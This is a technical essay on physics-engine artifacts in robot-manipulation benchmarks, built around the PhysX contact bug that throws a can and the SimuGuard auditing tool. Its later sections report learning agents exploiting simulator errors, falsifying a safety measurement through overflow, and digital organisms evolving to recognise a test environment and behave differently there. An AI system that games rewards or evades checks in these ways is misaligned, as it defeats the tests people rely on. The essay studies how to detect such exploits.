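Erez and colleagues did not treat stability as a sign of quality, because game engines often achieve it through artificial damping. Damping removes energy from everything that moves, so a faulty contact that would otherwise throw an object across the room only makes it twitch. If a bad contact adds 2 joules and unlisted damping removes 2 joules within the same few steps, even the largest work-energy residual of the run may stay small.

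Damping can also pass the energy check when the account lists it as an energy loss. Suppose a simulated arm has a 1 kg tool at the end of a light 1-metre link, and the motor fails while the link is horizontal. Without friction, the tool swings down and reaches the bottom with 9.8 joules, at 4.4 m/s. If the engine's default damping removes a fifth of that energy on the way, the tool arrives with 7.8 joules, at just under 4.0 m/s. The account still balances if it lists the damping as friction. But if the safety limit is 4.2 m/s, the simulated arm passes, while a real arm without that damping would fail.

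An auditor can check for this by listing artificial damping separately in the energy account and rerunning the test with the damping off. In the swinging arm, the tool's speed would then rise above the limit. If the simulation becomes unstable instead, the damping was hiding another fault, which a smaller time step or a different contact solver may help identify. Some damping belongs in the model because real joints have friction, but the engine can't determine how much. That requires letting the real arm swing and measuring how fast it slows down.

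## A can thrown out of its basket by a contact error

In one task of the RoboTwin suite, a two-armed robot has to put a drinks can into a basket. LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video together with its actions, placed the can in the basket and let go. Then, within one 4-millisecond step of the PhysX engine, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s while the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and RoboTwin scored the episode as a policy failure.

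Zhou and colleagues found this episode with SimuGuard, a plugin they wrote to audit RoboTwin and four other simulated benchmarks. In their preprint, they trace the error from the score back to a single constant in PhysX. They call motion a *contact artifact* if it starts at a contact and neither gravity nor the robot's touch explains it. An artifact lasts a single step, between two camera frames, so a video shows the can flying off but not the push that launched it.

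The can weighs 10 grams, so its kinetic energy after the step was

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 22^2 \approx 2.4\ \text{J}$$

The can would have to fall about 25 metres to gain that much energy. Delivering it within 4 milliseconds takes an average force of about 55 newtons, more than 500 times the can's weight. The can had 0.0002 joules one step earlier, so an energy account for the can alone would show the error immediately. A momentum balance over the can and basket together would probably miss it, as with the two overlapping blocks.

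### An overlap between objects that did not touch

PhysX represents the can as 22 convex pieces and the basket as 54. To find the distance between two pieces, it uses a 1988 method called GJK, named after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. Subtracting every point of one piece from every point of the other gives a new shape, and if the pieces don't overlap, the distance from that shape to the origin equals the gap between them. GJK builds a small figure inside the new shape, such as a line segment or a triangle. It keeps the part of the figure nearest to the origin, adds another point of the shape in the direction of the origin, and repeats until it can't get any closer.

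Triangles whose corners lie almost on a line cause numerical trouble, so PhysX replaces them with line segments. In version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, it does this to a triangle *abc* whenever

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, even a well-shaped one. The constant is the relative rounding error of single-precision numbers, which has no unit, but PhysX compares it with a quantity in metres to the fourth power. That works for large objects and fails for the small pieces of a thin basket wall.

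When PhysX drops a good triangle, GJK stops early and returns two points that aren't the closest ones. It also skips the check for whether the pieces are near enough to matter. In the can episode, it returned a distance of 27 mm for pieces that were 21 mm apart. PhysX then builds a contact from the faces that contain the two points. One of the points lies inside its piece or on the far side, so PhysX picks a face that points the wrong way. It adds the thickness of the piece to the gap and reports the total, here 27.5 mm, as the depth of an overlap, so a wider gap produces a deeper reported overlap.

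Zhou and colleagues recorded 99 artifacts in this task, with a median reported overlap of 21.5 mm. But in the 35 episodes they traced, the two pieces were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it. PhysX removes an overlap within the step. Removing 21.5 mm in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.36 m/s.

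The same arithmetic explains only part of the 22 m/s, since removing 27.5 mm in one step takes 6.9 m/s. The preprint doesn't explain the rest, but the solver's repeated passes may have contributed. In a separate test, a can pushed 20 mm into the basket floor left at 4.2 m/s with RoboTwin's 10 position passes and at 11.9 m/s with 32.

To confirm that the constant was the cause, the researchers ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions. It reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, which came from this task and one that stacks three bowls. They got none of these false contacts with the much smaller constant from PhysX 5.4.0, which rejects only triangles below about 0.06 square millimetres. Four real overlaps kept their depth. The researchers also changed only that constant in a copy of the simulator and ran RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations on 60 scenes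 per task. Episodes with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 in the can task and from 6 to 0 in the bowl task.

NVIDIA had therefore already fixed the problem in a later version of PhysX. But RoboTwin runs on SAPIEN, a simulator that bundles its own copy of PhysX, and SAPIEN 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 still include version 5.3.1. A reader needs the PhysX version number to know whether a result may include this error.

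Users had known about the explosions for years. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* has an entry called "Overlapping objects explode", which recommends capping the speed at which PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart. The entry covers objects that the user placed inside each other but doesn't mention false overlaps. *PhysX Best Practices* for O3DE, an open-source game engine, warns that objects touching terrain might "rocket into space" and suggests switching off a PhysX feature that stores contact data from one step to the next. This also helps with the can, whose false contact depended on data that GJK had stored five steps earlier. With the feature off, artifacts fell from 12 to 3 in 100 new runs.

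### How fast each engine removes an overlap

A false overlap does less damage in an engine that removes it slowly. Zhou and colleagues tested this by placing the can in its basket, without a robot, at 300 poses near the recorded one. Nearly all of these poses had a real overlap of at least 5 mm. They gave PhysX and MuJoCo the same collision pieces, masses and time step, and counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled 4 cm.

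| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver passes | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
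| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

At these exit speeds the can has about 0.38 joules of kinetic energy in PhysX and 0.0016 joules in MuJoCo. MuJoCo's slower removal reduces the unaccounted work by a factor of more than 200 but doesn't eliminate it. The amount depends more on the settings than on the engine. For example, turning up Bullet's error correction raised the can's exit speed from 1 m/s to 10 m/s.

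For a related type of collision shape, NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* gives two common pieces of advice, which are to make very light objects heavier and to give the solver more passes. Here, making the can heavier barely reduced how often it flew out, and more passes made it leave faster. Of the PhysX settings tested, only the cap on separation speed made a large difference.

The stress test starts from real overlaps, so it can't show which engine reports false ones. MuJoCo can report false overlaps too. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the engine reported a contact 243 mm deep between a mug and a plate in a microwave, with a force of 412 newtons. MuJoCo's own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s and the episode failed.

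PhysX can also throw objects when the overlap is real. In a standard test scene where a heavy cube lands on a light one, the overlap reached 32 mm and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s, nearly five times the highest speed a fall could produce in that scene. The smaller constant made no difference. In Rigid IPC, a research simulator that guarantees that bodies never intersect, the same two cubes came to rest.

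### How SimuGuard finds an artifact

At every physics step, SimuGuard records the motor commands, the position and velocity of every body, and the contacts. It then checks in three stages for objects that start moving faster than any known cause can explain.

The contact stage picks out an object that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s within one 4-millisecond step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 milliseconds and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.

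The gravity stage discards events in which the object was only falling. It compares the object's peak speed with $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, the speed gained by falling through a height $\Delta z$, and keeps the event only if the peak was more than 1.5 times that speed. In a task where the robot drops bottles into a bin, this stage correctly removed all 20 flagged drops.

The carrier stage deals with pushes that the robot passes on through another object. If the robot shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves too, even when the simulator has made no error. SimuGuard therefore discards an event unless the object moved at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever was carrying it.

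The detector was accurate in the can task. Five robotics engineers rated 60 clips without knowing where they came from. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 clips SimuGuard had flagged and in none of the 20 difficult clips it hadn't.

SimuGuard did much worse on RoboLab and RoboDojo, two benchmarks that run PhysX on graphics processors. One of the researchers watched 100 flagged and 100 unflagged episodes from each. After weighting for how common each type of flag was, only 26% of RoboLab's flagged episodes and 30% of RoboDojo's contained a real artifact. Many false flags came from a shelf rack that slid across a table and from fruit that overlapped its plate at the start. Only one of the 200 unflagged episodes contained a missed error. On RoboLab, a plain speed limit scored slightly better than SimuGuard on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, 41 against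 39 out of 100. The comparison favours the speed limit, which was tuned on the reviewed clips, while SimuGuard's thresholds were fixed in advance.

The depth of the reported contact helps separate real artifacts from false flags. On RoboDojo, only 8 of 62 flags with contacts shallower than 3 mm were real, compared with 24 of 38 with deeper ones. Keeping only the deep contacts raised the share of real artifacts from 30% to 65%, but discarded 29% of the real ones. On these benchmarks, a person still has to look at the clips before anyone corrects a score.

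### What an energy account would add

SimuGuard compares speeds, not work, so the energy an object has at the threshold depends on its mass. The can reaches the 0.5 m/s threshold with about 0.001 joules. A 5 kg toolbox that a faulty contact launches at 0.45 m/s gains 0.5 joules, about 400 times as much, but SimuGuard ignores it because its speed is below the threshold.

An energy account could instead calculate the work at each contact. If a contact gives a body an impulse $\mathbf p$, and the point of contact moves at $\mathbf v_{\text{before}}$ and $\mathbf v_{\text{after}}$, the work on that body is

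$$W = \mathbf p \cdot \tfrac12\,(\mathbf v_{\text{before}} + \mathbf v_{\text{after}})$$

For the can, that is 0.218 newton-seconds times 11.1 m/s, or 2.4 joules. A simple test is to add the work done on both touching bodies. The sum is zero or negative when a shoved basket pushes bread along, because the bread gains no more energy than the basket loses, but it is clearly positive when a false contact throws the can. This test would not need the gravity or carrier stages, because the contact does no work in a fall and a carrier loses at least as much energy as it gives. With MuJoCo's springy contacts, the sum would have to cover the whole contact instead of a single step.

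PhysX can report both bodies' velocities just before and after it solves the contacts, according to NVIDIA's *PxContactPairVelocity*, but the user has to request them for each collision pair, according to Docs.rs' *Enum physx_sys::PxPairFlag*. SimuGuard merges all contacts between two bodies into one entry, so an energy account would also have to store each contact point separately. Recording is already slow in RoboTwin, where SimuGuard adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to every 4-millisecond step. In Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's simulator for robots, it adds only 3 to 7% to the running time of an episode. Zhou and colleagues didn't build an energy account, so we don't know how much computing time one would add or whether it would produce fewer false alarms.

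### Replaying an episode exactly

When a failed episode contains an artifact, the policy might have failed without it. To test whether the artifact caused the failure, SimuGuard reruns the episode with the same actions and one change to the physics.

That requires a replay that matches the original exactly, because small differences in contact grow quickly. In PhysX, loading a saved state from the middle of an episode leaves objects millimetres to centimetres off their original paths, so SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and repeats every motor command from the first step. It also has to restore some hidden values. RoboTwin's success checks use the commanded gripper opening, and without that value only 7 of 12 replays had the right outcome. MuJoCo's solver starts each step from an earlier guess, which LIBERO's code overwrites, and without the recorded guess none of 33 replays matched. With this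 method, all 96 replayed RoboTwin failures matched the recording to the last digit, over 2.42 million steps.

The timing of the change matters as much. When the researchers changed a setting from the first step, even failures that contained no artifact turned into successes, because the new setting had altered ordinary contacts. So they made the change 0.1 seconds before the artifact and left everything earlier identical. Capping separation speed at 1 m/s then turned 18 of 21 failures with an artifact in the can task into successes. Making the can ten times heavier did so for 14, and running more solver passes did so for 12.

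For their corrected scores, they narrowed the change further by applying the cap only to the thrown object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. As a control, they applied the same cap to 133 episodes without an artifact, at the moment when the gripper first touched an object. No outcome changed. They had fixed this plan before running it, which makes the control more convincing.

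Exact replay doesn't extend to a different engine. RoboVerse's *RoboTwin → MetaSim / Sapien integration* describes an attempt to move RoboTwin's tasks into another framework. When objects moved by contact alone, they ended up within 5 cm of their final positions in the original in only about 26 of 46 tasks. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded actions in their repaired copy of PhysX, 27 of the 197 successes without a flagged artifact failed, because the smaller constant also changes ordinary contacts while the robot grasps an object.

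### Why the corrected scores disagree

Artifacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that involve thin-walled baskets or bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On replay, 21 of the 40 succeeded. Artifacts also appeared in 19 of its successes, and 10 of those failed on replay. Some of these successes may have been luck, since a can thrown out of the basket sometimes lands back in it.

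The researchers scored LingBot-VA and a second policy, HyVLA, in four ways. HyVLA works from camera images and a written instruction.

| Way of scoring | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As RoboTwin reported it | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Flagged episodes replayed with the short cap | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Flagged episodes dropped | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New runs with the cap always on | 87.1% | 78.4% |

The reported score counts every thrown object against the policy. The replayed score corrects for that but uses actions that the policy chose after seeing the object fly away. If the can stays in the basket during the replay, the robot may still reach for the place where the can originally landed. The result also depends on which bodies the cap covers and for how long. When the cap applied to every body until the end of the episode, it turned 32 of the 40 failures into successes instead of 21, and LingBot-VA's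 score became 91.9%.

Dropping the flagged episodes removes 40 of the 44 failures but only 19 of the 216 successes, so the score rises. This would be fair if the dropped episodes were no harder than the rest, but there is reason to doubt that. An episode ends as soon as it succeeds, while a failing one runs until time runs out, which gives an artifact more chances to occur. Also, 19 of the 40 dropped failures still failed on replay.

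Keeping the cap on throughout lets the policy react to what happens, but it changes every contact in the task, including those between the fingers and the object. LingBot-VA's success rate at placing various objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of the original 20 episodes had contained an artifact. One possible reason is that the engine may fail to separate bodies at all if the cap is too low, according to Unity's *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*.

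Repairing the constant avoids most of these problems because it removes the false contact and leaves the policy free to react. In new runs on the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and artifacts fell from 12 to 0. The gain in successes is uncertain. On the 83 scenes scored in both engines, LingBot-VA succeeded on eight only in the repaired engine and on two only in the released one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the repair had no effect. The evidence from HyVLA is stronger. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300 episodes, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to one.

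Which policy looks better also depends on the score used. HyVLA leads in the reported scores, LingBot-VA leads once the flagged episodes are dropped, and both succeed in roughly 97 or 98% of episodes in the repaired engine.

Artifacts also affect which scenes are used for testing. Before RoboTwin tests a policy on a scene, it runs a scripted demonstration that is given the exact position of every object, and it skips the scene if the demonstration fails. In the can task it skipped 22 scenes. The demonstration had an artifact in 16 of them, and 13 of those passed with the cap. Since the script doesn't use a neural network, these failures are good evidence against blaming the policy.

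### Tasks and benchmarks where the repair changed little

On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, the repaired engine made almost no difference, with LingBot-VA succeeding in 719 of 780 episodes, compared with 721 in the released engine. Outside the five container tasks, only 12 of its 146 failures contained an artifact. Over all 50 tasks, dropping every flagged episode raised its score from 90.8% to 93.0%. On most of the tasks, the failures were therefore probably caused by the policy rather than the engine.

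Artifacts were rare in benchmarks that run on MuJoCo. They appeared in 2 of 400 episodes in LIBERO and 5 of 300 in RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, and the objects moved slowly, never faster than 1.6 m/s. On RoboLab, removing the real artifacts changed one policy's score from 28.1% to 28.5% and another's from 8.8% to 9.1%.

RoboDojo is the most useful counterexample because it also tests policies on real machines. The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, and *RoboDojo* (2026) acknowledges that simulation can't fully capture contact. Zhou and colleagues ran eight models on the seven tasks that exist in both forms. The rank correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.81 both before and after they removed the artifacts, and the order of the models didn't change.

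Part of the reason is that most of these policies fail too often for artifacts to change their scores much. SimuGuard flagged 416 of the 2,880 episodes, and only 10 of those were successes. An artifact can lower a score only in an episode that would otherwise have succeeded, and five of the eight models succeeded in fewer than 16% of theirs. The correction also didn't bring simulated scores closer to real ones. X-VLA succeeded in 15.8% of simulated episodes and 3.3% of real ones, and the correction raised its simulated score to 16.7%, so artifacts don't explain why it does so much worse on the real robot.

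The researchers' own comparison with a real robot gave a different result. They ran five models on RoboTwin's five container tasks, then trained them further on real demonstrations and tested them on a two-armed robot in three similar tasks. The rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 in the released engine and 0.97 in the repaired one. Five models are a small sample, and some were nearly tied. Including HyVLA's 200 extra simulated episodes lowers the repaired figure to about 0.87, still a large improvement. A plausible reason the repair could matter here but not on RoboDojo is that these models are good enough for a thrown bowl to decide many of their episodes. These rankings measure success at tasks and do not measure safety around people.

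Even after the physics engine is fixed, a benchmark can mislead for reasons unrelated to physics. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that some tasks have shortcuts and that some reported gains are too small to be statistically significant.

The smaller constant also doesn't fix every false contact. On RoboDojo, the simulator calculated an overlap of about 13 mm between a test tube and a rack, and the tube flew off at 2.6 m/s. The overlap disappeared when the researchers computed the same step on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. The faulty constant doesn't affect the graphics-processor version, and the researchers haven't found what caused the overlap. On RoboLab, similar false contacts often involved the robot's own fingers. In one case, a finger and a bottle of dressing suddenly overlapped by 30 mm although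 the bottle had moved only 0.1 mm. A safety test that uses simulated finger forces could record a large force from such a contact even though the real fingers would barely have touched anything.

### Objects that start inside the floor or stick to the gripper

In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes, objects start as much as 37.7 mm inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s before the robot has moved. The objects come to rest before the policy takes over, so the success rate hardly changes. The tested policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way and 94.8% of the others. An energy account that started at the first step would show a residual from this motion, but an auditor could safely ignore it when checking the success rate, as long as the objects had come to rest before the test began.

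In RoboLab, an object sometimes stays attached to a finger after the gripper opens fully, and a speed check can easily miss this error. In one episode a plate rose 10 cm with a finger, and in another a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table. The researchers wrote a separate rule that flags an object if, half a second after the gripper opens, it touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In 10 of the 20 clips they checked, the object really was stuck to the gripper or passing through it.

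An energy account might not catch this either. The arm's motors supply the energy to lift the plate, so the account can balance even though a real plate would have fallen. Checking the contact forces is more promising. A dry finger can't pull on a plate, so if the forces that kept the plate up include a pull, the contact is wrong.

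## Agents that learned to exploit errors in simulated physics

The false contact that threw the can out of its basket mostly lowered the policy's score. When an error raises the score instead, the agent tends to learn to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, the usual trial-and-error method, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high one. This happens whether the reward came from good walking or from a faulty contact.

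### Why the best policy tends to have a large error

Part of the problem arises even without training. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 policies in a simulator and keeps the one with the highest measured reward, which is the true reward plus an error. If all the policies are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the chosen policy scored highest only because of its error, which averages about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. That average is 1.5 with 10 policies and 4.9 with a million.

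Usually some policies really are better than others. If the true rewards also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and are independent of the errors, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the winner's expected error among 1,000 policies is

$$3.2 \times \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

When the two spreads are equal, this is 2.3 standard deviations of the error. The winner is then a good policy, but error accounts for half of its measured lead over the average.

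Errors in simulated contact are usually close to zero but occasionally enormous. Suppose one policy in 1,000 triggers an error that multiplies its score by fifty. Someone who tests a single random policy will almost certainly miss the error. But a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such policy, and a batch of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. The developer will then pick that policy because it has the highest score.

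Training selects policies that benefit from errors in the simulated physics, and it also builds on the behavior that exploits those errors. If a small twitch of the foot earns slightly more reward than it should, later policies will twitch more. Rerunning the highest-scoring policy in the same simulator does little to expose the problem. Fresh runs would lower a score that came from lucky starting positions, but an engine error that depends on the policy's own movements comes back every time. To expose it, the developer has to change the physics, for example with a shorter time step or a different engine, or try the policy on a real robot.

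### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

In the best-known example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics simulator (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each time step, hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while seekers scored the reverse. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and they moved by applying a horizontal force to their own bodies.

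Over roughly the first 110 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers thought no further strategies would emerge. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because a seeker on top of a box could grab it and keep applying the movement force to itself without touching the ground, which moved the box too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

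An energy account can fail to detect box surfing if it lists the movement force as a motor. Suppose the seeker and box together weigh 20 kg, the movement force is 60 newtons and the floor resists with 40 newtons of friction. Starting from rest, they cover 2 metres in 2 seconds and reach 2 m/s. The movement force does 120 joules of work and friction removes 80. The remaining 40 joules equal the kinetic energy, so the residual is zero.

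The momentum balance fails because the seeker and box gained 40 newton-seconds of forward momentum, while friction, the only external horizontal force, pushed backwards and should have removed 80. The unexplained 120 newton-seconds equal the movement force times 2 seconds. A real motor on the seeker would have pushed back against the box or the floor, but nothing in the simulation received the opposite push. A person sitting on a real box can jerk it along a little, but then friction with the floor supplies the forward momentum.

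This check also fails when the agents run across the floor, because the movement force has no opposite push there either. That is acceptable on the floor, where the force can stand for legs pushing against the ground, but a seeker on a box can't reach the ground. A more useful check for this game would allow the movement force only while the agent touches the floor, and only up to the limit of friction.

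Box surfing therefore came from an error in how the designers modelled the agents' movement. MuJoCo correctly computed the motion from the forces it was given, so a shorter time step wouldn't have prevented it. The researchers' statistics on the agents' behaviour would barely have revealed it, because surfing only slightly increased the movement of boxes during the game.

The hiders also exploited a fault in the simulated contacts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, reports that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. MuJoCo's slightly soft contacts probably let the ramp sink into the wall until the shortest way out was on the far side. If so, the energy account and the momentum balance may both hold, because the hider did the work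 and the wall's push is listed as a contact force. A log of how deeply objects overlap would detect the fault more directly.

According to Packt Hub's summary of the project, seekers also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. A run-up at 3 m/s provides only enough energy to rise 46 centimetres. Any extra height must have come from the movement force or a faulty contact, and telling which would require a log of the work done by each. OpenAI warned in its blog post about the project that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways.

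### Evolved creatures that gained free energy

Researchers had seen similar behaviour long before in digital evolution, where a program copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from the field, including several in which virtual creatures gained energy from errors in the simulator.

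In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. Some of his swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator used a simple Euler method, whose errors accumulated when parts moved fast. If this was the explicit rule from the spring example, the energy gained per step grows with the square of the frequency, so a spring oscillating five times as fast as the one in that example would gain 25% per step instead of 1%. Creatures with fast, light parts would therefore have had an advantage. An energy account would easily reveal this gain, and a shorter time step would reduce it.

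Sims's jumpers exploited an error in collision handling. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error launched it into the air. Forces between two parts of a body can't lift the whole body unless the ground also pushes on it. If the log contained no matching push from the ground, both the momentum balance and the energy account would fail.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that set its time step automatically. To save computing time, it took longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable. This meant that a creature's body plan affected how accurately it was simulated. Evolution then favoured creatures with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between two steps, before the simulator detected the collision, and the push that corrected the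 overlap made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

These stories show that such exploits happen, but they are poor evidence of how often. Lehman and colleagues looked for surprising anecdotes and picked 32 from 90 submissions, covering work by more than 50 researchers. The stories rarely include the forces or energies that an auditor would want to check.

### The Open Ant's jittering feet

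*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a 1.2 kg four-legged robot, along with a MuJoCo model of it. The robot is modelled on the Gymnasium Ant, a simulated creature that researchers often use to test learning methods. In early experiments, policies trained in the simulator made the robot's feet jitter by switching the motors rapidly between extremes. This moved the simulated robot forward and earned a high reward, but it did not move the real robot forward.

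This exploit might satisfy both physical balances, because the motors supplied the energy and friction with the floor supplied the forward push. Vibration can also move real objects, such as a phone that buzzes across a table. But the simulated floor responded to rapid shaking differently from the real one, and finding that difference required a test on a real floor.

Lupu and colleagues tested for the difference by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the robot slid along the ground. They changed the softness and damping of MuJoCo's contacts to prevent the sliding. Other teams can easily copy this test, although it only rules out sliding under the commands they try. The researchers also added a 0.12-second lag to the motor model to make up for a controller that reacted too aggressively. The lag probably weakened the exploit as well, because a simple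 lag of that length would cut a jitter of 10 cycles per second to about an eighth of its size.

They later trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tested ten on the real robot, chosen so that their simulated speeds were spread evenly from 13 to 23 cm/s. All ten walked in the right direction, so the simulator was good enough for basic walking. But the policy that was fastest of all 2,304 in simulation came only sixth of the ten on the robot. We would expect this if the top simulated score was partly error. The evidence is weak, though, because each policy had only ten minutes on the robot, and the less capable ones kept getting tangled in its cable.

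### A humanoid that moved on its hips

Some behaviour that looks like an exploit breaks no physical law. Sumeet Batra and his colleagues wanted to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, sorted by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground. They told Dharna and colleagues that, to see what would happen, they removed the task's standard rule that ends a run when the humanoid's torso drops below a set height. They had assumed that a humanoid couldn't move forward without its feet touching the ground. But it immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso, hands and feet in the air.

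An energy account should not flag this, because the joint motors did the work and friction at the hips pushed the body forward, so energy and momentum should both balance. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless describe the humanoid, along with the hide-and-seek agents, as exploiting bugs in the engine's code, although the humanoid behavior they report involves only a missing rule. The friction at the hips might still be unrealistically low, but nobody could tell that from the simulation alone.

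Sims scored his walking creatures by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, hoping that they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. If a 2-metre pole topples without its foot slipping, its tip hits the ground at 7.7 m/s with no motor. The energy comes from the creature's starting height, which an energy account already includes. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to fall before scoring it.

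### What an exploit does to a safety test

If a policy relies on a physics error, the safety test measures behaviour that the real robot can't reproduce. Suppose a policy like the early Open Ant ones completes 10,000 simulated runs without exceeding a speed limit. Jittering doesn't move the real robot forward, so its sensors soon report situations that the policy rarely met in simulation, and its response to them is largely untested. The bound of 3 violations in 10,000 runs applies only to the simulated robot, and more simulated runs won't help because the same floor error affects all of them.

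An exploit is more dangerous when it falsifies the safety measurement. In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The controller had to brake the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues explain that these controllers created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the pilot.

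An energy account that used the recorded force could have caught this. A 20-tonne aircraft that lands at 70 m/s has 49 megajoules of kinetic energy. If the aircraft stopped with no recorded braking force, the account would be missing nearly all of that energy.

The same selection problem applies when a developer picks a policy for its safety record. Out of 1,000 candidates, the policy with the fewest simulated violations will tend to be the one whose violations the simulator most underestimates. To support a safety claim, the developer should therefore retest the chosen policy under conditions that weren't used to choose it, ideally on hardware.

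Unintended behaviour with valid physics affects a safety test differently, because the real robot may well behave the same way. A simulated humanoid sliding across the floor on its hips, or a tall machine toppling to gain speed, is a useful warning, and the right response is to change the requirements or the reward. Restoring Batra's height limit would make training easier, but a test with that limit ends when the robot falls. A real humanoid's motors still work after it falls over next to someone, and the test would not show how it moves then.

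### Patches, penalties and checks during training

Patching works well for a known error. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum size for creatures and adjusted the time-step formula, and the results became more realistic. But a patch covers only the errors that someone has noticed. William Punch used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms in an energy model that physicists had vetted. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, then ended the collaboration when the next results broke a different physical law.

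A penalty reduces the reward for an exploit but doesn't make the exploit impossible. Without a penalty, hiders in OpenAI's game sometimes picked up a box and ran away with it forever, which breaks no physical law. Baker and colleagues therefore deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside the play area. Whether this is enough to deter hiders from running away depends on how often the penalty applies. A game has 144 scored steps, and a hider that stays hidden throughout earns 144 points. Running away would still be worthwhile if the penalty applied once, but not if it applied at every step.

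A more general approach is to check physical laws during training and withhold the reward whenever the simulation breaks one. This can catch exploits that nobody anticipated, provided they violate one of the laws being checked. An energy account would probably have stopped Sims's twitching swimmers, and a momentum balance would have stopped box surfing, but neither would reliably have stopped the Open Ant's jitter. Neither Baker et al. nor Lupu et al. trained with such checks, so we can't judge from their work how well the checks would work during training.

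Agents are likely to learn to exploit the tolerance of a check as well. Suppose the simulator takes 2-millisecond steps and ends a run whenever one step adds more than 0.1 joules of unexplained energy. An agent that gains 0.09 joules at every step never triggers the check, but it gains 45 watts of unexplained power, enough to lift the Open Ant almost 4 metres every second. The check therefore also needs a limit on the total unexplained energy accumulated during a run. If the limits are too tight, ordinary contact errors will end runs in which the agent exploited nothing, and the agent may learn to avoid touching things.

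The check also has to run in the same episodes that produce the reward. Charles Ofria learned this when he tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves there. When he made the inputs match those of the main environment, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He succeeded by tracking their copying rates in the main environment. Similarly, a simulator that passes the floating-astronaut test before training may still violate conservation of momentum in contacts that the agent discovers later.

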